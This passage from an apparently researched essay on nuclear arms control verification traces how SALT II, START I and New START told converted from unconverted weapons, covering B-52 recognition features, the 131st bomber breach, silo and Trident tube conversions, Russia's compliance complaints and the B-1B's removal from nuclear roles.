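The Air Force originally planned to put strakelets on all 96 B-52Hs as well, at a cost of $35 million, or about $365,000 per aircraft. GAO doubted the need for this. Air Force officials had told it that the B-52H's larger turbofan engines already made it look different from other B-52s, and that the Soviet Union had recognised this difference in the discussions leading to SALT II. Engineers confirmed that the B-52H did not need the extra cooling air. GAO suggested that a cheaper mark might do, if the aircraft needed one.

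Observers could tell a B-52H from a B-52G by its engines, but not a converted B-52H from one still waiting for conversion. The Air Force planned to install strakelets gradually from 1983 to 1990, so converted and unconverted B-52Hs would be in service together for some time. Without a visible difference between them, all 96 B-52Hs would have counted as cruise missile bombers from the first conversion. Together with the 98 B-52Gs, that would have made 194, when the United States had room for about 130.

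American officials nevertheless counted the converted B-52Hs one at a time, which the treaty allowed only if satellites could tell them from the rest. AirVectors reports that the B-52Hs never received strakelets, but that each converted aircraft got a pair of "elephant ear" antennas on the rear fuselage solely as a recognition feature.

This account comes from a secondary source and deserves some caution. The antennas' military designation, AN/ALT-32, is a type given to jamming transmitters, so they may have had another purpose at some point. But the treaty required a mark of this kind, and dummy antennas would have met the weaker test as well as strakelets did. The Air Force would have needed them only until it converted the last B-52H, which it expected to do in 1990. After that, the engines alone would have identified every B-52H as a carrier.

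### The 131st bomber

On 12 November 1986, workers at Kelly Air Force Base in San Antonio pushed the 131st converted bomber out of its hangar. It flew to Carswell Air Force Base, near Fort Worth, on 28 November. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52* called it a B-52G, but it was almost certainly a B-52H, because the Air Force had already finished converting the B-52Gs. In mid-1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *The 131st bomber won't be the most popular aircraft* reported that 64 more conversions would follow the first 130. The total of 194 equals 98 B-52Gs plus 96 B-52Hs. On those figures, the 131st conversion was the thirty-third B-52H.

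The Reagan administration dated the breach of SALT II to 28 November, when the bomber joined its unit. Under the treaty text on the Federation of American Scientists site, the breach appears to have happened on 12 November, because a converted bomber was counted as soon as it left the workshop.

John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, had used the treaty's rule a few months before, in a memorandum to Reagan with the same title as the one from November. He wrote that the United States would stop observing the treaty when the bomber rolled out of the plant, and he advised delaying the rollout until near the end of the year. An earlier breach might disrupt arms talks in Geneva and a summit expected in December, provoke Congress while it was still deciding the defence budget, and become an issue in the November elections. He expected the delay to cause some loss of production efficiency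 but no significant military harm.

By late November the bomber was already outdoors. Al Keel of the White House staff, who put his own name in place of Poindexter's on the November memorandum, called the choice of date "somewhat arbitrary". Officials also disagreed in public about when the violation began. In the Los Angeles Times article *With B-52 Conversion, U.S. Will Exceed SALT II Limits This Week*, some said it had begun when the aircraft left the building, and others said it would begin at Carswell.

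The administration was open about the breach. Reagan had announced in May that the United States would equip a 131st bomber without making compensating cuts. His staff planned to notify congressional leaders and allies in the last days before the deployment, and then have the Pentagon issue a short statement. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, wanted a four-page announcement in Reagan's name setting out Soviet violations. The White House staff preferred the short version because they wanted to present the deployment as the result of the May decision, not a new one. They wrote in their draft that the United States had "passed out of technical observance of SALT II".

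The bomber landed with equipment to carry twelve cruise missiles but no missiles on board. It still counted toward the treaty limit, which covered bombers equipped for cruise missiles whether or not they were carrying any, so the Pentagon could not have denied the breach by pointing to the empty pylons.

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, called the deployment a major mistake. On 5 December the Soviet Union said that the American decision gave it grounds to consider itself free of its commitments, but that it would keep to the treaty "for the time being".

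Soviet satellites could have photographed the bomber at Kelly before it left for Carswell. But the Soviet government did not need satellites to learn of the breach, because Reagan had announced it six months ahead and American newspapers had followed the count. The episode is therefore weak evidence that analysts could identify the marks from orbit, and no evidence that they could have detected a secret carrier.

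The Air Force retired its last B-52G in 1994. Many went into storage in Arizona, where they still counted under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia. The Air Force had to destroy 39 of them to help meet the treaty's limits, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Last B-52G Falls to New START*.

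## Missile silos and submarine tubes

A satellite can see most of the surface of a bomber parked outdoors, but a ballistic missile spends nearly all its time under a heavy lid in its launcher, which is either a silo or a submarine tube. SALT II's type rule for launchers therefore worked well only as long as each type of launcher held only one type of missile.

### What a silo lid covers

A silo for a MIRVed missile could look exactly like one for a single-warhead missile, because the same silo could hold either. Crews could replace an SS-18's single-warhead front end with a MIRVed one without changing anything a satellite would see once the lid was shut. A silo built for a large missile could also hold a smaller one.

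Engineers could even enlarge a silo without changing anything at the surface. SALT II let each side increase a silo's original internal volume by up to 32 per cent, by making it wider, deeper or both, according to the treaty text on the Federation of American Scientists site. Because volume rises with the square of the diameter, using the whole increase for width would have made the silo about 15 per cent wider. For a silo 5.5 m across, that is about 80 cm, which a military satellite could have measured while the lid was open. But if engineers only made the silo deeper, its mouth would have stayed the same.

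American analysts could still tell some types of silo apart. But knowing the type of silo did not tell them which missile was inside.

### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The problem came up at two missile fields in Soviet Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. In October 1972 American intelligence counted 120 launchers there for the SS-11, an older and smaller missile that was not MIRVed. By 1976 the fields had 180 launchers, all of the type that analysts associated with the MIRVed SS-19, but some held SS-11s. Fred Iklé told Henry Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* that there was "no hard evidence on the mix".

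Iklé wrote in the autumn of 1976, the day after the Soviet delegation made a large concession at a meeting in Geneva. It would count every launcher of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 towards the ceiling of 1,320, except those at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, which it wanted to treat as a special case. The delegates said that more of the launchers there held non-MIRVed missiles than MIRVed ones. Iklé was encouraged, partly because this was the first sign that the Soviet Union had put SS-11s into SS-19 launchers at only two fields.

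More than half of the 180 launchers, or at least 91, did not hold MIRVed missiles. The number may well have been 120, if the SS-11s counted in 1972 were still there and the 60 additional launchers held the SS-19s. That split is inferred from the two American counts, and neither government gave it in the talks.

The Soviet Union had a fair complaint, since the type rule would misclassify a large group of its missiles. To escape the rule, it needed a visible difference between the two groups of launchers, but American analysts considered all 180 to be one type. The Americans also had to consider that crews could later replace an SS-11 in its silo with an SS-19, and a satellite would see the exchange only if it passed overhead in clear weather during the work.

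The final treaty followed the American position. Its Fourth Common Understanding on MIRVed launchers put "all ICBM launchers in the Derazhnya and Pervomaysk areas" into the MIRV count. Because the negotiators named the places, an analyst could classify a silo there by its location alone, and nobody had to argue about whether it belonged to the SS-19 type.

If 120 of the launchers held SS-11s, then nearly a fifth of the 608 launchers of MIRVed ICBMs that the Soviet Union declared in 1979 held missiles that were not MIRVed. The overcount constrained the Soviet Union little at first, because SALT II capped launchers of MIRVed ICBMs at 820, which left room for 212 more. But it also gave the Soviet Union a reason to put MIRVed missiles in those launchers, as the Americans feared. The launchers already counted as MIRVed, so replacing all 120 SS-11s with SS-19s would not have raised the Soviet total.

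### A rule for later conversions

The negotiators wrote the Fifth Common Understanding to prevent another Derazhnya. It applied when either side built or converted a launcher after the treaty entered into force, or significantly changed a launcher's main visible structure. Launchers for MIRVed missiles then had to be distinguishable from launchers for other missiles "on the basis of externally observable design features". The requirement covered both kinds of launcher, so a government could not mark one and leave the other ambiguous. Submarines with MIRVed missiles also had to differ visibly from submarines without them.

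The requirement was closer to the EOD for existing bombers than to a FROD, because a silo for single-warhead missiles only had to look different and could still be large enough for a MIRVed missile. But the words "design features" suggested a difference built into the launcher, and probably ruled out one made only with paint.

Designers could make more visible differences in submarines than in silos. Satellites can count a submarine's hatches, and a longer missile may need a taller hull. Little of a silo is visible except its lid and the equipment around it. SALT II also banned new fixed ICBM launchers, so the rule applied to silos mainly when they were converted.

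SALT II also exempted programmes already under way when Carter and Brezhnev signed it. The Soviet Union could finish converting its silos as planned, whether or not the results were distinguishable. The requirement for new work never took effect, because the treaty never entered into force.

Inspectors later solved part of the problem that satellites could not. New START counts the warheads actually on each missile, and inspectors may check by looking at a missile's front end. Its predecessor, START I, attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate. The change made a large difference to the Minuteman III, which SALT II had listed as MIRVed. In *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*, the nuclear weapons analyst Hans Kristensen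 (2018) reported that the United States had 399 of these missiles in silos in September 2017, each with one warhead. He estimated that the same force could carry 800 warheads, and a satellite could not have confirmed that it carried fewer.

### Launchers that had lost their purpose

The type rule was deliberately written to disregard what an owner meant to do with a weapon, so it also covered launchers that the owner no longer meant to use. SALT II exempted one such group by name: 177 old U.S. launchers for the Atlas and Titan I, the country's first ICBMs. These launchers were out of service and partly dismantled, and the treaty left them out of the count without requiring any further work.

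START I, in force until December 2009, was stricter. A launcher counted until its owner had converted or destroyed it by the treaty's procedures, which were expensive. Disused launchers that had not been through these procedures became known as "phantom" delivery vehicles. Inspectors could visit them, but they were not part of any nuclear war plan.

Phantoms make an arms control count overstate the force that a country is ready to use, so the country can later report large reductions without giving up anything it wanted. Some phantoms carried over into the New START count. Nearly two years into the treaty, Kristensen's *New Detailed Data For US Nuclear Forces Counted Under New START Treaty* found that the reductions the United States had reported came partly from eliminating "phantom platforms", aircraft that still carried accountable equipment but no longer had a nuclear mission. Other changes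 in the numbers only reflected which weapons were in overhaul at the time.

New START made it easier to remove such items. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) calls the treaty's conversion and elimination provisions "far less demanding" than those of START I. One reason was that Russia had complained about the cost of the old rules, according to Pavel Podvig, who runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018).

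Satellites still helped confirm that a silo was gone. The owner had to keep the silo visible from space during the work and for 60 days afterwards, and the other side could send inspectors within 30 days of being notified that the work was finished. The owner could not level the site until the 60 days had passed or an inspection had taken place. A wrecked silo is well suited to this kind of checking because it is large and cannot move.

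An empty silo looks like a full one when its lid is closed. New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. The higher limit was meant to restrict how many empty launchers a country could keep ready to fill. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Sets Numbers for New START*, the United States planned to keep 454 silos, 400 with missiles and 54 empty but "warm", meaning crews could reactivate them. All 454 counted towards the 800 limit.

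The United States did not count four silos that it used only for training. They were at its three operational ICBM bases, two of them at F.E. Warren in Wyoming. Russia objected in 2018 that the Americans had arbitrarily renamed silos declared under START I as training launchers, calling them "training silos", a category that New START does not contain. The silos were replicas that could not launch a missile, so the United States argued that they did not meet the treaty's definition of a training launcher, which must be "full-scale".

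Podvig mostly agreed with the United States but thought it should show why it had stopped treating these silos as launchers. That would not have been difficult, since F.E. Warren had once offered the public a tour of its training silo.

At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, the United States had already converted five ICBM silos to hold missile defence interceptors. The two governments agreed that the United States would exhibit these silos within three years of the treaty's entry into force, to show that they could not launch ICBMs and to record their distinguishing features. Russia could then ask for one more exhibition, to check that the United States had not converted them back.

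### Four submarines with cruise missiles

The US Navy had the largest group of American "phantoms", launchers that still counted under START I although they no longer carried nuclear missiles. It had built 18 Ohio-class submarines, each with 24 tubes for Trident nuclear missiles, and in the 2000s it converted four of them to carry conventional weapons. Their 96 tubes still counted because the navy had not eliminated them in the way the treaty prescribed.

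To convert each submarine, the navy fitted 22 of its 24 tubes with canisters that each hold seven Tomahawk cruise missiles, 154 in all. It turned the other two tubes into chambers that let divers leave the submarine underwater.

A satellite could see this difference only when a hatch is open. Under the open hatch are seven small round covers, where a Trident submarine has one opening about two metres wide. A Tomahawk is a little over half a metre across, so at a resolution of 10 to 15 cm each cover would span about four or five resolution widths, which should be enough to see the pattern. With the hatches closed, the submarine has the same two rows of lids as a sister ship carrying nuclear missiles.

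An open tube shows something close to a FROD, because a Trident missile cannot fit while the canister is there. A closed lid hides this difference, so a satellite would have to pass over while tubes were open, and it would photograph only those tubes. Engineers could presumably also remove the canisters, though they would then have to restore any launch equipment removed during the conversion.

New START excluded the four submarines from the count and relied on inspections to check that they still qualified for exclusion. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the United States had to exhibit each submarine once within three years to confirm that its launchers could not fire ballistic missiles. After that, Russia could inspect the group up to six times over the life of the treaty, but could inspect any one submarine no more than twice. The submarine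 had to be in port at a base that Russian inspectors were already visiting, and the inspectors could choose two tubes to examine each time.

Six inspections of two tubes each come to twelve looks at 96 tubes. How much reassurance that gives depends on how many tubes one suspects. Suppose the navy had secretly restored four of the 24 tubes on one submarine and the inspectors picked two at random. The chance of finding at least one restored tube would be

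1 − (20/24 × 19/23) ≈ 0.31,

or a little under one in three. A second inspection with a fresh random choice would raise it to about 53 per cent. If the navy had restored every tube, the first inspection would have exposed the violation with certainty. The arrangement was good at detecting the complete return of a submarine to nuclear service and poor at detecting a small violation, which fits the American standard of effective verification.

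Satellites alone could not have provided that, but they were useful for following the submarines in and out of port. A long stay in a shipyard would have given Russia a reason to use one of its inspections.

### The 56 disabled Trident tubes

The other 14 Ohio-class submarines kept their nuclear missiles, but the United States reduced the tubes on each from 24 to 20, which cut the total from 336 to 280. With 454 silos and 66 nuclear bombers, the American total came to 800, the limit under New START. If the other 56 tubes had still counted, it would have been 856.

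According to Kristensen's analysis of the published data, the navy disabled the first tubes only after September 2016, more than five years after the treaty entered into force, and had finished by September 2017, before the February 2018 deadline. In the last six months of that period, it disabled 20 tubes on five submarines, two of which were in dry dock for refuelling.

A submarine fires a Trident using a gas generator, which produces the pressure that pushes the missile out of the tube before its own motor ignites. To disable a tube, the navy removed its gas generator and bolted the cover shut, according to *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*.

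The treaty's Protocol let the owner of a launcher choose among several ways to convert it. The owner could make the tube too short or too narrow for the smallest ballistic missile in its submarine fleet. It could also remove launch equipment, as the United States did, or devise its own procedure. Whatever the method, the converted tube had to be unable to launch a missile, and the other side had to be able to confirm that.

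Removing launch equipment is simple and cheap, but the change is hard to see from orbit. The tube stays the same size, and its bolted lid remains in its row with the other 23. The only visible sign might be that this hatch stays shut whenever the crew opens the rest. An analyst would have to photograph the same submarine many times to notice this, and even then could not be sure.

An agreed statement allowed a submarine to have some tubes converted and others not, but required the owner to exhibit one of each kind side by side so that inspectors could learn the difference. After every conversion, the submarine had to be available for inspection at a base for 30 days. The disabled tubes no longer counted, but they stayed open to routine inspection for the rest of the treaty's life. In SALT II terms, the two kinds of tube had a functionally related difference, but satellites could not observe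 it.

### Could Russia confirm the result?

Russia announced in February 2018 that it had met its limits, but said the United States had not properly met its own. Russia said it could not confirm that the United States had made the converted weapons unable to perform their original role. The Foreign Ministry later said these weapons were 56 Trident launchers and 41 B-52H bombers.

Within weeks, Vladimir Ermakov, the ministry's director for arms control, said that Russia could discuss extending New START only after the United States fully returned to the "spirit and the letter" of the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* (2019) records that Russia also took the unprecedented step of writing to the US Congress about its complaint.

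Russia objected that the US Navy could reverse its conversion of the submarine tubes. Crews could unbolt a cover and put a gas generator back, and the tube could fire a Trident again. Podvig understood that the United States did not dispute this. It replied that New START did not explicitly require a conversion to be irreversible, and that Russia could send inspectors to check the tubes for as long as the treaty lasted.

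The two governments interpreted the word "confirm" differently. The United States held that the treaty required confirming only that a tube could not launch a missile on the day of the inspection, which an inspector could do by looking inside and finding no gas generator. Russia wanted assurance that the tube would still be unable to launch one a few months later, which this check could not provide.

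Podvig at first leaned towards the Russian view and suggested that such a tube was a "non-deployed launcher", which would have meant it counted towards the limit of 800 again. The comparison with silos gives this view some support, because the United States counted 54 empty silos that it kept ready to reactivate but did not count 56 tubes that it could also have restored. The tubes differed from the silos in that they were missing some equipment and had their lids bolted shut.

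After a reader pointed Podvig to the Protocol's passage on procedures, he saw that an owner could use any one of the listed methods, and conceded that Russia's point was "not as strong as I thought it is". The treaty also gave Russia little remedy. If a procedure was ambiguous, the converting side had to demonstrate it to the other side, but the treaty did not require the demonstration to convince them.

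Podvig proposed a more permanent change, pouring concrete into the tubes. One reader objected that the weight would upset the submarine's buoyancy, and Podvig answered that a partial filling would do. Concrete at the bottom would make the tube too short for a missile, which is the first method in the Protocol. An inspector could check the depth with a measuring tape. The concrete would also have cost more to install and much more to remove. The same reader pointed out that launchers for one of Russia's submarine missiles, the SS-N-23, have no gas generators, so a rule about removing particular parts cannot apply equally to both navies.

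The navy's next class of missile submarine, the Columbia, will have 16 tubes instead of 24, according to Kristensen. Leaving eight tubes out of the design costs less than removing them later, and inspectors won't need to check that they are gone.

The 56 disabled tubes mattered more to the count than to the military balance. Kristensen reported that in September 2017 the 212 Trident missiles loaded on American submarines carried 945 warheads, and that the 240 missiles the United States was prepared to deploy could carry nearly 2,000. The United States could therefore have added about 1,000 warheads without restoring any of the disabled tubes. Restoring all 56 and loading each with a missile carrying eight warheads would have added 448 and required more work. Podvig likewise replied to his readers that the United States had a large capacity to add warheads with or without the tubes.

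That makes it unlikely that the navy chose the method to cheat, but it does not resolve Russia's legal complaint. In 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement setting out their disagreement, but they never issued it. They were still discussing the complaint in the treaty's consultative commission in 2019.

The American answer depended on inspections, which both sides suspended in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. The United States responded by withholding updated data from 1 March of that year and notifications about missiles and launchers from 1 June, according to the State Department (2025). From 2020 until the treaty expired in February 2026, Russian inspectors could not look under the bolted covers, and Russian satellites could see only the lids.

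## The B-1B: covered attachment points and the end of a nuclear role

The Air Force had to show that its next bomber, the B-1B, did not carry cruise missiles. It received the first operational B-1B in June 1985 and the last in May 1988, according to the U.S. Air Force's *B-1B Lancer*. It never equipped the fleet for long-range cruise missiles, but the designers had left room for them, and two test aircraft had flown with them. So when the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in July 1991, they needed an agreed way to tell the other B-1Bs from those two.

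### What each kind of bomber cost

START I limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and to 6,000 warheads, of which at most 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. For bombers, the negotiators charged a set number of warheads according to category. These are the charges in Article III of START I:

| What the bomber is equipped for | American bomber | Soviet bomber |
|---|---|---|
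| Nuclear ALCMs with a range over 600 km | 10 warheads for each of the first 150, then the number it is equipped for | 8 warheads for each of the first 180, then the number it is equipped for |
| Other nuclear arms (bombs and shorter-range missiles) | 1 warhead | 1 warhead |
| Non-nuclear arms only | None | None |

An American bomber without cruise missiles therefore counted as nine fewer warheads than one with them. In January 2005 the United States had 81 deployed B-1s, counted as 81 warheads, and 95 B-52s equipped for cruise missiles, counted as 950, according to State Department data in the Acronym Institute's *US - Russia Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (2005). The American total was 5,966, which was 34 below the ceiling. If the B-1s had counted as cruise missile carriers, 55 of them would have filled the remaining places at ten warheads each, and the other 26 could have counted as up to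 20 each. That would have added as many as 989 warheads and put the United States well over the limit.

When the treaty was signed, the B-1B could not enter the non-nuclear category. Only "non-modern" heavy bombers could, meaning those of a type that had first arrived at an air base more than ten years earlier. The B-1B would not reach that age until mid-1995.

START I kept the type rule for cruise missile bombers but exempted bombers that were not equipped for the missiles and were "distinguishable" from those that were. It also exempted any type that had never flown with such missiles. Of the bombers then in existence, only the B-1 had flown with them without entering service as a carrier, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Letters Exchanged by the Heads of Delegation*, an official American commentary. The B-1 therefore needed its own agreement.

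START I also replaced SALT II's separate tests for functional and external differences with a single test. In the definitions on the Federation of American Scientists site, "distinguishable" refers to the "totality of functional and external differences". If the inspecting side judged that satellite observation might be inconclusive, differences visible during an inspection were enough.

### The features in Annex G

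The treaty's data on weapons are in its Memorandum of Understanding, and Annex G of that memorandum lists the features of a B-1B without cruise missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Opening Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXVI (Part 1)* (2004) repeats them.

Such a B-1B had no large vertical blade antenna on top of the fuselage near the middle of the wing. This was the only distinguishing feature on the side of the aircraft that faces a satellite. From directly above, a blade antenna would look like little more than a line, but a slanted view or a long shadow could reveal it. Its absence did not limit what the bomber could carry. The antenna presumably belonged to the test aircraft, and engineers secretly refitting an ordinary B-1B would have had no reason to add one, so it could help an analyst identify the two known test bombers but not a secretly refitted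 one.

The B-1B's underside had joints for attaching pylons, and the Air Force had to cover five or seven of them on each side of the fuselage "by a process equivalent to welding". One more joint on each side stayed open because mechanics used it to jack up the aircraft. The covers limited what the aircraft could do, since crews could not hang a missile pylon from a covered joint. But the covers were underneath the aircraft and painted over, so only an inspector could see them.

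A converted B-1B had room for 22 missiles, 14 outside and eight inside, but START I allowed no more than 20 on an American bomber. Two of the external positions would have held one missile each, and the Air Force had never built pylons for them. The two governments agreed not to count those positions as long as their joints stayed covered, which brought the total down to 20.

A movable bulkhead separated the forward and intermediate weapons bays, and the Air Force had to leave it in its factory position. In that position neither bay could hold a long-range cruise missile, so the bulkhead also limited what the aircraft could do. An inspector could see it when the bay doors were open, but it was not visible by satellite.

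The bay doors all had to be 4.56 m long, so an American ALCM, at about 6.3 m, would not fit through the opening. The doors could not be seen from orbit, but an inspector could measure them with a tape while they were shut. This was useful because access to bombers on alert was restricted. According to the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 4 to the Inspection Protocol*, no more than four inspectors could examine an alert bomber, for no more than 30 minutes, and they could measure only the closed bay doors. The door length let inspectors check the size of the bays without going inside, although it did not restrict the aircraft any further than the bulkhead did.

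Satellites could therefore see only the feature that did not limit the bomber, so no item on the list would have worked as a FROD under SALT II. The list was usable under START I because that treaty let inspectors check the features that satellites could not see.

The inspectors also needed a cruise missile carrier to compare with an ordinary B-1B. Normally a government listed the technical details of its carriers and then showed how its other bombers differed. The United States' only B-1 carriers were the two test aircraft, which were usually exempt from inspection, so it agreed to exhibit them.

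### Keeping the equipment away from the bases

Ambassadors Linton Brooks and Yuri Nazarkin, who headed the two delegations, exchanged letters on the B-1 when the treaty was signed. They accepted the Annex G features and agreed that the Air Force could not keep certain equipment at B-1 bases, namely pylons for long-range nuclear ALCMs, the fixture for loading those pylons, the rotary launchers that held the missiles inside the aircraft, and special equipment for moving the bulkhead. Ordinary machinery such as forklifts was allowed.

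These bans were meant to make the Air Force send a B-1B to a depot, a major repair facility, before it could carry cruise missiles. The American commentary predicted that this would be "easily observed if it occurred on a large scale". Satellites could detect an unusual number of bombers arriving at a depot, though not the covers themselves.

In February 1991 an American under secretary of state told the Soviet negotiators that the best estimate for converting each aircraft was 11.5 to 13.5 days, which covered moving the bulkhead and restoring the joints. Crews would restore the joints at a depot. They could move the bulkhead at a base but would probably do that at a depot too. The figures were for information only and did not bind the United States.

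At that rate, converting the 81 B-1s of 2005 one at a time would have taken between two and a half and three years. If the depot could work on ten at once, it would have taken about four months, which would probably have given the other side time to notice but not much time to respond. The estimate left out how many missiles and pylons the Air Force had available, which also matters.

The ambassadors exchanged letters again to settle a problem like the one the Tu-142 had posed under SALT II. The Soviet Union had 37 Tu-95RTs, maritime patrol aircraft built on the same airframe as the Tu-95 bomber. It agreed to supply photographs and information on their distinguishing features, to exhibit one aircraft, and to show the other 36 if the United States asked. It also had to base them away from heavy bombers. The United States could therefore examine all 37, which SALT II had not allowed for the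 Tu-142.

### Were glue and rivets equivalent to welding?

The letters made every deployed B-1B open to inspection between 45 and 165 days after START I entered into force. In December 1995 the United States told the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the body that handled disputes under the treaty, that it had met this obligation and considered the issue resolved.

Five months later it announced that it was changing the covers because its engineers had found design faults that made the existing ones unsafe, according to the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Supplemental Documents* (2002). The new covers would have a stronger bond. Inspectors would no longer see soft sealant around the edges, and they would see an open drain hole in the circular covers. The Air Force planned to refit the entire operational fleet in about six months.

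Such work normally belonged at the repair facility, but to save time the Air Force did some of it at the bomber bases. That weakened one of the assurances behind the agreement, because a satellite watching for aircraft at the repair facility would have missed mechanics working on the joints at Ellsworth or Dyess, the two main B-1B bases. The replacement also showed roughly how permanent the covers were, since the Air Force expected to reach the joints on every bomber within half a year while keeping the fleet in service. To carry missiles, the aircraft would still have needed pylons and other equipment.

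The issue was still open eight years later. American officials had explained the bomber's status to the Russians in April 1999 and again in the commission that summer. On 24 March 2004 the United States delivered a further statement meant to settle the matter. In it, the United States acknowledged that START I did not define "process equivalent to welding" and described what the Air Force had done.

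Mechanics removed the old covers. They spread metal epoxy, a strong adhesive, on the oblong covers and the surfaces beneath them, pressed the covers into place, and riveted them. They glued the circular covers the same way but secured them with bolts. Then they painted over everything. The United States held that these steps "taken together" were equivalent to welding.

An inspector would see only the painted oblong and circular covers, not the glue, and would have to take its strength largely on trust. To compensate, the United States offered to show the Russians every B-1 present at every B-1 base. It would send a schedule within 30 days. The inspections would begin within 60 days of the schedule's arrival, end within another 90, and not count against Russia's annual quota. At each base, American officials would first explain how the covers had been replaced and account for any absent aircraft,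 which inspectors could see on later visits.

The United States also promised to give notice of future changes to the covers. It could make a change first and report it afterwards if flight safety was at stake, which was the reason it had given for the 1996 change.

The offer was good evidence that no B-1B had pylons at the time, but weaker evidence about the future, because a bonded cover that the Air Force had already replaced once could come off again. The United States addressed this in its statement by repeating that any restoration of the joints would take place at a major repair facility and that it had no plans to return the B-1 to a nuclear role.

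For some types of missile, the parties had accepted a much weaker measure. The Minuteman II and Minuteman III used the same first stage, so the United States marked each one with a permanent decal reading II or III to let inspectors tell them apart. A decal does not limit what a stage can do, and anyone could swap it. But inspectors only needed the decals to check the number of stages at a site against the declaration, while the count of hundreds of warheads under a treaty ceiling depended on the B-1B's covers.

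### START II and a change of role without conversion

The joint covers did not stop a B-1B from dropping nuclear bombs. This mattered little under START I, which counted each bomber without cruise missiles as only one warhead. START II, which the United States and Russia signed in January 1993, would have counted the number of nuclear weapons each bomber was equipped to carry. The Nautilus Institute's *B-1B Lancer Nuclear Rerole Plan* (2001) and related pages on American nuclear planning put that number at 16 bombs for each B-1, or about 1,000 for a fleet of 63. START II would have limited each side to 3,500 warheads, so the B-1s would have taken up more than a quarter of the American total.

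According to the Federation of American Scientists' *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993), the treaty allowed each side to reorient up to 100 heavy bombers to a conventional role without physically converting them, provided they had never counted as cruise missile carriers under START I. These bombers would not count against START II's warhead limits, though they would still count under START I. The owner could return them to a nuclear role, but only once.

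If a government reoriented only some bombers of a type or variant, those bombers had to differ in a way "observable by national technical means" from the ones that kept a nuclear role. A bomber that later returned to a nuclear role also had to be observably different from others of its type and variant, presumably so that the other side could track which aircraft had used their one permitted return.

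The required difference was closer to an EOD than to a FROD, since it did not have to prevent the bomber from performing a nuclear role. If the United States reoriented all its B-1Bs together, as it intended, it would not have to mark any of them. Russian analysts would then have to rely on an American declaration and inspections of bomber bases, because the aircraft would look exactly as it had before.

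START II never entered into force, so neither side tested these provisions, but the Pentagon did prepare for a possible return of the B-1 to a nuclear role. The bomber left the American nuclear war plan on 1 October 1997. The Nautilus Institute found that the military still kept a "nuclear rerole plan" for it, with spare nuclear bombs in reserve, while the Air Force was describing it as "conventional-only". The institute accepted that START II would have allowed a single return, but argued that keeping the option undercut the American goal of making disarmament transparent and irreversible.

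In its 2001 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon decided to end the B-1's nuclear capability, according to the Nautilus Institute. That decision makes the 2004 assurance more credible than the same assurance would have been in 1998. The Annex G features would not have helped Russia tell the two situations apart, because they concerned only cruise missiles.

### Welded sleeves and cut wires

Like the "phantom" launchers on submarines, the B-1B bomber still counted as nuclear under arms control treaties for years after it lost its nuclear mission. The Air Force began converting the fleet in November 2007, while START I was still in force, and finished in March 2011, a month after New START took effect.

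Mechanics made two changes to each aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force. They welded a cylindrical metal sleeve into the rear attachment point of each set of pylon joints so the old cruise missile pylons would no longer fit. They also removed two cable connectors from each weapons bay that only nuclear weapons used. Without them, the signal that prepares a nuclear weapon for arming could not reach it. *START Lanced the B-1's Nukes* (Pawlyk, 2017) quotes a B-1 avionics manager who said the Air Force also cut out bundles of wire and finally destroyed the pylons.

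The conversion went further than anything in Annex G because it affected bombs as well as cruise missiles. It also made a return to cruise missiles harder, since the Air Force would have to remove the sleeves and build new pylons. But none of this could be seen by satellite, because the sleeves are under the aircraft, the connectors are inside it, and satellite images can't show whether a missing pylon is in a warehouse or has been scrapped.

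New START therefore required the United States to exhibit the converted B-1B once. The State Department listed this among four required exhibitions that the two sides had completed by 2012. In 2017, Pawlyk reported that ten Russian officials still came each year, alternating between Ellsworth and Dyess, to confirm that the Air Force had not reversed the conversion.

Taking its sixty or so B-1Bs out of the count spared the United States about that many further cuts. In March 2012 it still had 812 deployed missiles and bombers without them, against a limit of 700 that would apply from 2018.

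Kenneth Vantiger, an arms control analyst at Air Force Global Strike Command, told Pawlyk that the government was not looking to undo the conversion, though "anything is possible with money and time". Richard Aboulafia, an aviation analyst at the Teal Group, a consultancy, thought that refitting the aircraft for nuclear weapons would cost relatively little, and that helping it get through modern air defences would cost more, at least $2 billion to $3 billion.

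That expense matters most for a bomber that drops bombs over its target. A cruise missile carrier can launch from outside the defences, so it could do without much of the extra protection. Carrying cruise missiles was the mission of most concern under START I, so Aboulafia's first figure is more relevant, and it suggests that reversal would cost little.

### The pylons return

The Air Force later became interested in using the attachment points, which it calls hard points, for conventional weapons. Casem's *Expanded carriage demonstration showcases possible B-1B capability* describes a demonstration that the Air Force held in the late 2010s at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Crews hung an unarmed conventional cruise missile from a pylon on one of the original hard points. Officials said that six of the aircraft's eight hard points could still carry weapons. Using them might increase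 the B-1B's load from 24 weapons to 40.

The crews also moved the bulkhead, which lengthened the intermediate bay from 180 inches (4.57 m) to 269 inches (6.83 m). The original length almost exactly matches the door length in Annex G, and the new length is enough for an ALCM. A test officer said that the change took "a few work shifts" and was just as easy to reverse. The bulkhead had therefore been a much weaker barrier than the covered joints, and its effectiveness had depended largely on the ban on keeping bulkhead-moving equipment at B-1 bases.

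The officer in charge of the programme said the added capacity would be for conventional weapons only, which would keep the aircraft within New START. START I's agreement on the B-1 had barred crews from attaching any pylon to a covered joint. New START exempted bombers that could not deliver nuclear weapons, so the United States could reuse the joints as long as the aircraft stayed non-nuclear.

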